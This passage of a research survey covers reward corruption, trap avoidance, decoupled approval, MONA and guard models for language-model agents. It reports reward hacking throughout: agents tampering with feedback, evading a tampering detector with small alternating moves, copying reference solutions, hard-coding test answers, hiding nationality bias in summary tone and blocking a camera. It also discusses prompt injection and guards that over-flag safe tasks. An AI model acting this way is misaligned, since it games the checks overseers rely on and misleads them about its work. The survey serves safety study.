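If the two reports had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was wrong but not which. The general theorem therefore requires either a report from a safe state or enough reports that most must be correct. If at most q states can be corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward when it can observe each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. For q = 3, that means seven states, because at most three reports can be wrong and at least four must be correct. With six, the reports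 could split evenly. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can use standard methods to learn to act well, and its average regret per step falls to zero.

### Four kinds of evidence

Everitt and colleagues apply this condition to four sources of evidence about rewards.

| Source | Where the agent can learn about a given state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
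| Observed human actions | Mostly in states a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever the agent can hear or read them | Plausibly, because there are many such places |
| A supervisor's evaluations | Wherever the supervisor can reach the agent, including a secure laboratory | Plausibly, because the laboratory is safe |

The entry for human actions is the least obvious. When a person who knows the true reward chooses one action over another, the choice gives information about that reward, mainly in the states the actions lead to. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a robot can go to either of two states by itself or let a person's action influence which state comes next. Whenever the robot is in state 2 and leaves the choice to the person, it sees the person choose the action that favours state 2, but half the time they end up in state 1.

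One explanation is that the person likes state 2 but manages to stay there only half the time. Another is that the person wants to leave for state 1 and succeeds half the time, but the robot's sensors misread the action. Both explanations predict the same observations. State 1 provides no further evidence, because the person's actions have no effect there. A robot that assigns a low probability to sensor faults will stay in state 2 permanently, which is the worst it could do if its sensors are faulty.

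The weakness here is that the robot has to be in state 2 to see the informative actions. A demonstration that engineers recorded in advance and the agent studied in the laboratory would avoid this problem as easily as a story would. What matters is where the agent receives the evidence, regardless of whether it consists of single rewards or whole trajectories. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

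### Errors that a vote can't correct

An agent could also find a place where its story channel carries only stories about the agent's greatness. The theorem covers this if there are few such places, but it doesn't cover a bias that affects every story, such as storytellers all leaving out the danger of ice. A vote among seven stories can't correct a mistake they all share. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased selections of stories, and people who systematically choose badly, probably call for different assumptions.

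Lasting interference is another problem. If the agent reprograms the device that delivers the stories even once, every later report may be false, wherever the agent goes. For the theorem to cover this case, each state would have to include whether the device still works. Every state with a broken device would then be corrupt. These could make up half of all states, and the agent might have no way back to the others.

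If no other evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent chooses at random among the states that look good instead of taking the best-looking one. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the agent would choose among at least about 32 states with very high observed rewards, so it would probably miss the corrupt one. Its long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with almost 1 for the learners described earlier. This guarantee holds only if there are many good states and the agent can first visit them all and then stay in the one it chooses.

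### Environments with no way back

The decoupled-feedback theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes dead ends. The learner in the proof walks at random until it has received every available report in every state. For a five-square corridor without ice, the bound on the expected time is 512,000 steps. The bound is very loose, but with the ice in place a random walker would fall long before finishing. The theorem also concerns rewards, not values. Even a perfect report on the ice would give only its true reward, which is 0 in the corridor, so the agent would still have to work out what happens next.

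Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why exploration alone cannot solve this. She defines a *trap* as a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, its first action may be irreversible. Standard algorithms with performance guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts afresh. When neither assumption holds, algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

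Kosoy therefore lets the agent *delegate* a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It acts for itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action. In the two-action example, it delegates the first step. If the advisor takes action A, the agent rules out the hypothesis that A leads to the trap and can take A from then on.

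For a planning horizon of H = 1/(1−γ) steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to H<sup>3/4</sup>, and the number of delegations at most in proportion to H<sup>1/4</sup>. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 steps are a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and 10 delegations. The constants matter, though, since having four times as many hypotheses makes both bounds at least eight times larger. The agent can become better than its advisor, who only has to be safe and occasionally right.

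### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for most real environments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace it with a measure of similarity between situations. Their agent tries to maximise the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. With a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The researchers therefore want the *total* extra risk, compared with a human mentor, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps.

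They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Situations can fall into so many groups, each with its own right answer, that the agent never asks about most of the groups.

It becomes possible if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition *local generalisation*:

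$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here μ(s,a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe, π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. In state s, following the mentor's advice for s′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between s and s′. The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers, but before each action it looks for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action. If that state is too far away, it asks the mentor. Wrong actions are then rare, and each one adds little risk because the agent takes it only near a state where the mentor chose the same action.

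The corridor example shows why distance matters. The mentor may step right on square 3, but the same step on square 4 is fatal. An agent that treats neighbouring squares as familiar could copy the step on square 4 and end up on the ice. To avoid this, it has to set a stricter threshold and ask more often.

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't by itself earn any reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also perform well, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than T. The rate for both is roughly

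$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is how many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps asks in about 3% of them if n = 1, but in 53% if n = 10. The researchers say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs perfect measurements of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

This agent never uses a reward signal, so a faulty one can't mislead it, but it treats every answer from the mentor as correct. Kosoy's agent knows the reward function from the start. None of these guarantees covers an environment with both dead ends and unreliable evidence about what is good.

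### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

An agent may also be able to influence the person who evaluates it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can tamper with any feedback it receives. Their agent learns from *approval*, a score that a person gives an action, taking its later consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that score.

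Suppose the agent either works, which deserves a score of 1, or tampers, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. An agent that asks for a score for the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the scores with decoupled approval if the agent tampers half the time.

| Action it asks about | Score if it worked | Score if it tampered | Average |
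|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering raises both averages equally, so working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers. In the policy-gradient version of the method, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, the same effect appears in the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

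Here δ(s,k) is the untampered score for the action k that the agent asks about, and c<sub>s′</sub> is the amount tampering adds. Because c<sub>s′</sub> doesn't depend on k, its effects cancel out on average.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all actions by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper. Even then, working would have the higher average if the agent tampered in fewer than one step in ten. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds more generally, but they have not proved it.

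The method was tested in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the stored value is ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
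| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Replacing ordinary rewards with approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and a detection led to a penalty and could end the episode. It worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46% of episodes.

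The approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could provide scores of that quality. People would have to judge the likely results of actions that they never see, and do so with far fewer than the roughly 100 million training steps used here.

Decoupled approval also doesn't keep an agent out of dead ends while it learns. On square 4 it might ask about turning back and, in the same step, walk onto the ice. Uesato and colleagues describe a slower alternative in which the agent proposes an action, waits for the score, and takes the action only if the score is high enough. This would stop the agent from stepping onto the ice, much like the human blocking that Saunders and colleagues used, but a person would have to approve every step.

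### Whether a learner uses the evidence

More evidence helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah (2026) tested this with three language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. In the game, one of two options pays a point each round, and a reporter announces the results. After round 4, the payouts may have swapped, the reporter may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened. If the reports suddenly reverse, a swap and a lying reporter explain the reversal equally well, as with the mirror worlds. The model then sees one verified record, which shows a single round's true result next to the reported one. Since a reporter that starts lying never stops, this record is enough to tell a swap from a lying reporter.

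| Model | Lying reporter identified | Honest reporter cleared, nothing changed | Honest reporter cleared, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

The models identified almost every liar but often classified honest reporters as liars too, even when nothing had changed. The low scores in the last column partly reflect trouble with the prompt, since Llama gave the right answer only 74% of the time when the prompt stated it outright. But Qwen 72B classified the honest reporter correctly every time when the prompt stated that nothing had changed, and only 62% of the time when it had to infer this from the record. The verdicts on honest reporters also depended on irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered. In a safety problem, an agent that misjudged honest reports this way could dismiss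 a correct warning as a sensor fault.

The models also usually failed to act on a correct diagnosis. A separate prompt asked them to choose between two new options, where the right response to a lying reporter was to do the opposite of what its reports suggested. When they had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models chose the right option 12 to 20% of the time and Llama 37 to 44%. All three models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current models that reason before they answer may do much better.

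## Language-model agents: scoring each step or the whole trajectory

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The state is the task and everything that has happened so far. An action is usually a message or a *tool call*, such as a request to open a page or delete a file. An early mistake can ruin the task many steps later, so developers have to decide whether to score each step or the whole trajectory when they train or monitor an agent.

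### One score for every action

An *outcome reward* scores the finished trajectory, and a *process reward* scores each step. *TRCA* (2026) describes a typical outcome reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

A common way to train on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and every action in attempt i receives the same advantage:

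$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the outcome of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes in the group. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each action receives about +1.7 in a successful attempt and about −0.6 in a failed one. If a failed attempt consists of 40 sensible tool calls and one that deletes the wrong file, all 41 receive about −0.6. As with RLSF, the penalties on the sensible calls cancel out only if those calls also occur in successful attempts.

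*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a second problem. GRPO compares every step with the mean μ, but μ describes the agent's prospects only at the start of the task. If deleting the file makes success impossible, the agent's later steps can't change the outcome, yet GRPO still penalizes them. Knox and colleagues' regret measure would penalize only the deletion. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an outcome reward provides a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer.

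### Marking the working in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward on mathematics, where a step is a line of working. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school problems. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback required less labelling. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and reducing those cases required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In the paper's best system, 3.4% of correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in earlier work.

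*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels for single steps. For each problem, a reward model rated many solutions, and the highest-rated one was chosen. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of problems when the reward model was trained on step labels, and for 72% when it was trained on final answers. The experiment tested how well the reward models recognised good solutions, but did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

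Step labels suit mathematics because whether a line is false doesn't depend on what follows it. But the step onto the ice breaks no rule, so a person labeling it has to know what comes next.

### Step rewards for long tasks

Step rewards for agents often come from outcomes instead of human labels. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several such methods, including a reward model that rates each action by its promise and its progress toward the goal. This rating estimates value, so "process reward" covers both judgements of whether a step is correct and forecasts of where it leads.

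Another approach compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. If several attempts reach the same page of an online shop, the learner can compare the average outcome after each click. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds this comparison to GRPO and reports gains of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

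These local comparisons can mislead because the outcome after a click also depends on everything the agent does later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each comparison by the share of the variation in returns that comes from the action itself. If the choice of click explains a fifth of the variation and later luck explains the rest, the comparison gets a fifth of its full weight. The method outperformed the baselines on ALFWorld, on WebShop and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, but sets the mixture by how uncertain the model was about each choice. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

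*AttnSR* (2026) traces the agent's final response back through the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of earlier text influences the next. Earlier steps with a strong influence receive more of the credit or blame. On ScienceWorld, this improved results throughout training and required 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. A further test showed that the benefit depended on which steps received the rewards, and that adding step rewards alone was not enough.

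*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) tests a dialogue agent's response by restoring a simulated conversation to a given point, trying the response and continuing for a few turns to see its effect on the user. With the same total number of turns, this worked better than scoring complete conversations. Looking two turns ahead worked best, since a shorter horizon missed delayed effects and a longer one added noise from later responses. Most real tasks don't let an agent return to an earlier state like this.

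Some of the reported gains are small enough that other details of training could matter as much. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent's best validation score was 35.0% with the baseline method. It fell to 33.1% when the researchers corrected how the method calculated advantages across each attempt, and rose to 38.2% when they also changed how they averaged the training loss. All of these studies measured how well agents did their tasks, which doesn't show how well they avoid harm.

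### When the outcome itself is wrong

Better credit assignment also makes an agent better at *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want. During the training run in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, for example, coding agents searched the project's version history for the reference solution instead of solving the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work.

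Scoring longer stretches doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate test, MindEval, improved at first and then declined. Agents trained either way also exploited some of the same weaknesses, for example by asking several questions at once.

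Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that passing later rewards back to earlier steps can also teach an agent to prepare a reward hack several steps in advance, through actions that each look acceptable on their own. They call this *multi-step reward hacking* and define it as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

### Foresight from the overseer

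MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its agent chooses the action that maximises the reward for the current step alone:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first term, r<sup>I</sup>, is the ordinary immediate reward. The second, r<sup>A</sup>, is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent completes a trajectory as usual, and the algorithm then splits it into single steps and trains on each as a separate episode. Later rewards are not credited to earlier actions, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

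In the corridor, if the overseer knows about the ice and gives the step onto it an approval of −1, the agent learns to turn back without falling. If the overseer doesn't know and approves equally of walking on and turning back, the agent learns nothing about square 4 however often it falls, because MONA never passes back the −1 for the slide. The agent therefore depends entirely on the overseer's foresight to avoid dead ends, unlike agents that learn from the outcomes of trajectories.

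With perfect foresight, nothing is lost. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the MONA agent also acts optimally. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\,V^{\text{expert}}(s')\,\big]=\arg\max_a Q^{\text{expert}}(s,a)$$

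The agent takes the best first step assuming the expert will take the remaining steps, so in principle it can become better than the expert.

The overseer's approval of an action must not depend on the action's observed consequences. Otherwise, an agent could earn approval through a reward hack that the overseer hadn't noticed. This rule excludes several automatic ways of producing step rewards, including running the task to the end from each step and basing the step's reward on the result. Those methods can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, but for the same reason they can also reward unforeseen hacks.

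### Three tests of MONA

In each of the three test environments, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, including rewards for intermediate steps. The two methods differed in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to consider how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test was correct but used a list that was already in order, so its code passed by returning the input without sorting it. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It had a lower measured reward but did better on separate,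 high-quality tests.

The second environment was about loan applications. The agent wrote a summary of each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

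$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The ordinary agent exceeded this level. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to do this. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it can work even after an agent has learned the trick.

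Farquhar and colleagues then tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish each application. The MONA agent soon learned to influence this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

### Costs and criticism

An agent that learns only what its overseer can foresee will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those.

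MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, so developers should choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) points out to Lindner, one of MONA's researchers, that easy tests in this environment are also correct. If the first reward depended only on correctness, MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replies that the model scoring the tests probably also gave thorough ones higher scores, as a human would, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the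 good behaviour also depended on an overseer that scored them slightly lower.

Filan also raises Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be wrong about it, and that an agent can learn to propose actions that merely sound promising. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the opening of a book, and the overseer approves because the book will sell well, without realising that it will become propaganda. MONA's theory allows for this, since the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval.

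In the original tests, the overseers were programs with good information. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried a learned overseer, which used two classifiers to predict whether a move was part of intended behaviour or a hack. The first two rows of the table come from data the MONA team released, and the last comes from Heath's training run.

| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
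|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety, because the agents usually failed at everything, including hacking. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to hack.

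### A harmful trajectory made of ordinary steps

A second use of trajectories is to recognise danger in an agent that someone else has trained. Developers often run a separate model, called a *guard*, that judges what the agent does. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a guard may need the whole trajectory. An agent encounters an instruction that someone has hidden in the material it works with, a trick called *prompt injection*. It then skips a verification step and posts an unverified summary of social media to Discord, a chat service.

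Summarising social media and posting to Discord are both ordinary actions. The harm comes from the missing check between them, so someone who saw only the final post couldn't tell that anything was wrong. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) makes the related point that guards mostly check for forbidden actions and so can miss an obligation that the agent never fulfilled.

ATBench has 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. They average nine turns, and the agents have access to a large collection of tools. In some trajectories, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Each label applies to a whole trajectory, and five reviewers checked the labels. The tests included general models and *AgentDoG* (2026), a guard trained to judge complete trajectories. The false-alarm rates in the last column follow from the published precision and recall.

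| Model | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 89% | 61% |

Half of the trajectories in this benchmark are unsafe, but the share would be far lower in ordinary use. If one trajectory in a hundred were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 98% of GPT-5.4's alarms would be false. Stronger models have appeared since this test, so current error rates may be lower. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to moderate conversations, flagged only 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories.

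The models were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 34% of unsafe trajectories and the type of failure in 13.5%, compared with 47% and 16.5% for AgentDoG. Some of the labels are debatable, since people agreed on the type of failure only 67% of the time. Even so, a model may detect a disaster from its consequences without identifying the step that led to it, and a guard needs to identify that step to intervene in time.

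Training on trajectories helps. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 more trajectories and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a separate set of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. On ATBench, it identified the source of the risk 32% of the time, up from 7%.

### Judging an action before the agent takes it

To prevent harm, a guard has to judge an action before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents TS-Guard, which assesses each proposed tool call in three stages. It predicts whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call itself is unsafe. It receives the history as well as the proposed call, so it can take earlier steps into account when assessing a single action.

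Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, built training data that isolates the first unsafe action. They started with a synthetic trajectory in which that action is known, kept everything before it, and generated two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and completes the task another way. Like the walks that turn back at square 4, the safe continuations show that the earlier steps did not make the trajectory unsafe. A separate harmless trajectory uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

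The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks of whole trajectories and two of single actions.

| Guard | Whole trajectories | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, without guard training | 70.5% | 79.3% |

AgentDoG is based on the model in the last row. Training it on complete trajectories made it slightly better than that model at judging trajectories and much worse at judging single actions. Transfer from partial to complete trajectories worked better. When Zheng and colleagues added labels for partial trajectories while keeping the total number of examples the same, average accuracy on complete ones rose from 80.4% to 83.8%.

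The guard could also detect some dangers it had not been trained on. A version trained on only two sources of risk, malicious users and prompt injection, was 74.9% accurate on six others. The untrained model scored 49.6%, and a version trained on all eight sources scored 76.8%.

Zheng and colleagues found that guards tend to make mostly one kind of error. In one comparison, AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard correctly classified 74.7% and 94.4%. StepGuard's first version was too strict, like AgentDoG. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, giving more weight to whichever class it classified less accurately. The trained version correctly classified 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones, so it still wrongly flagged about one in five safe cases.

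### How early the alarm comes

A guard that must decide early has less evidence. *HINTBench* (2026) contains trajectories in which an agent takes risky actions without being attacked. The best average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 80.3 on full trajectories. When the researchers ended each unsafe trajectory just after its first risky action, the best score fell to 64.4, and the model with that score tended to label the trajectories safe. Specialised guards mostly scored below 40.

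*JANUS* (2026) measures the same effect with a guard called VANGUARD on three benchmarks. When the guard could use only the first quarter of a trajectory, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 17.5% with half the trajectory, 12.1% with three-quarters and 7.2% with all of it. Early warning was hardest on a benchmark of planning risks, which often can be recognised only from later context.

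An early alarm can also be false. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested when monitors raise alarms on 9,429 trajectories of coding agents. One monitor raised more than three-quarters of its alarms on harmless code, before the agent had done anything wrong. A benchmark that counted only whether an alarm occurred would credit this monitor with catching those agents. Felicia and colleagues conclude that monitors searching for suspicious patterns in code cannot identify when an agent goes wrong, and that no existing method combines few misses, few false alarms and good timing.

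*StepSafe* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a monitor counts as stopping an attack only if it intervenes at or before the step that people marked as harmful. This does not show whether the agent was already in a dead end by then. The benchmark trajectories are also short, with few actions before the harm, so they provide little evidence about warnings far in advance.

Long tasks also make false alarms more serious. StepSafe counts a trajectory as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 17% of safe tasks with nine actions and 64% of those with 50.

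*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) derives a danger score for the whole trajectory from the language model's internal activity. The score can change as each new part arrives, so the method could in principle also give a warning partway through.

### Effects on safety and task success

Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on a working agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With StepGuard, attacks succeeded 77.3% less often than without a guard. Their success rate fell to 1.2% on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn. The agent's performance on harmless tasks dropped by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

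The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, where users directly ask for harmful things. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. No other guard in the comparison clearly struck a good balance. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the guard on longer tasks or against attackers who adapt to it.

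In these tests, the guard blocked actions without changing the agent, which could propose the same dangerous action again. ToolSafe passes the guard's assessment back to the agent, which can use it when deciding what to do next. Developers can also use a monitor's judgements in training, either by penalizing the trajectories it flags or by leaving them out. In experiments with coding agents, penalties reduced reward hacking more than leaving trajectories out did. But when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties also did more damage to the agents' coding ability.
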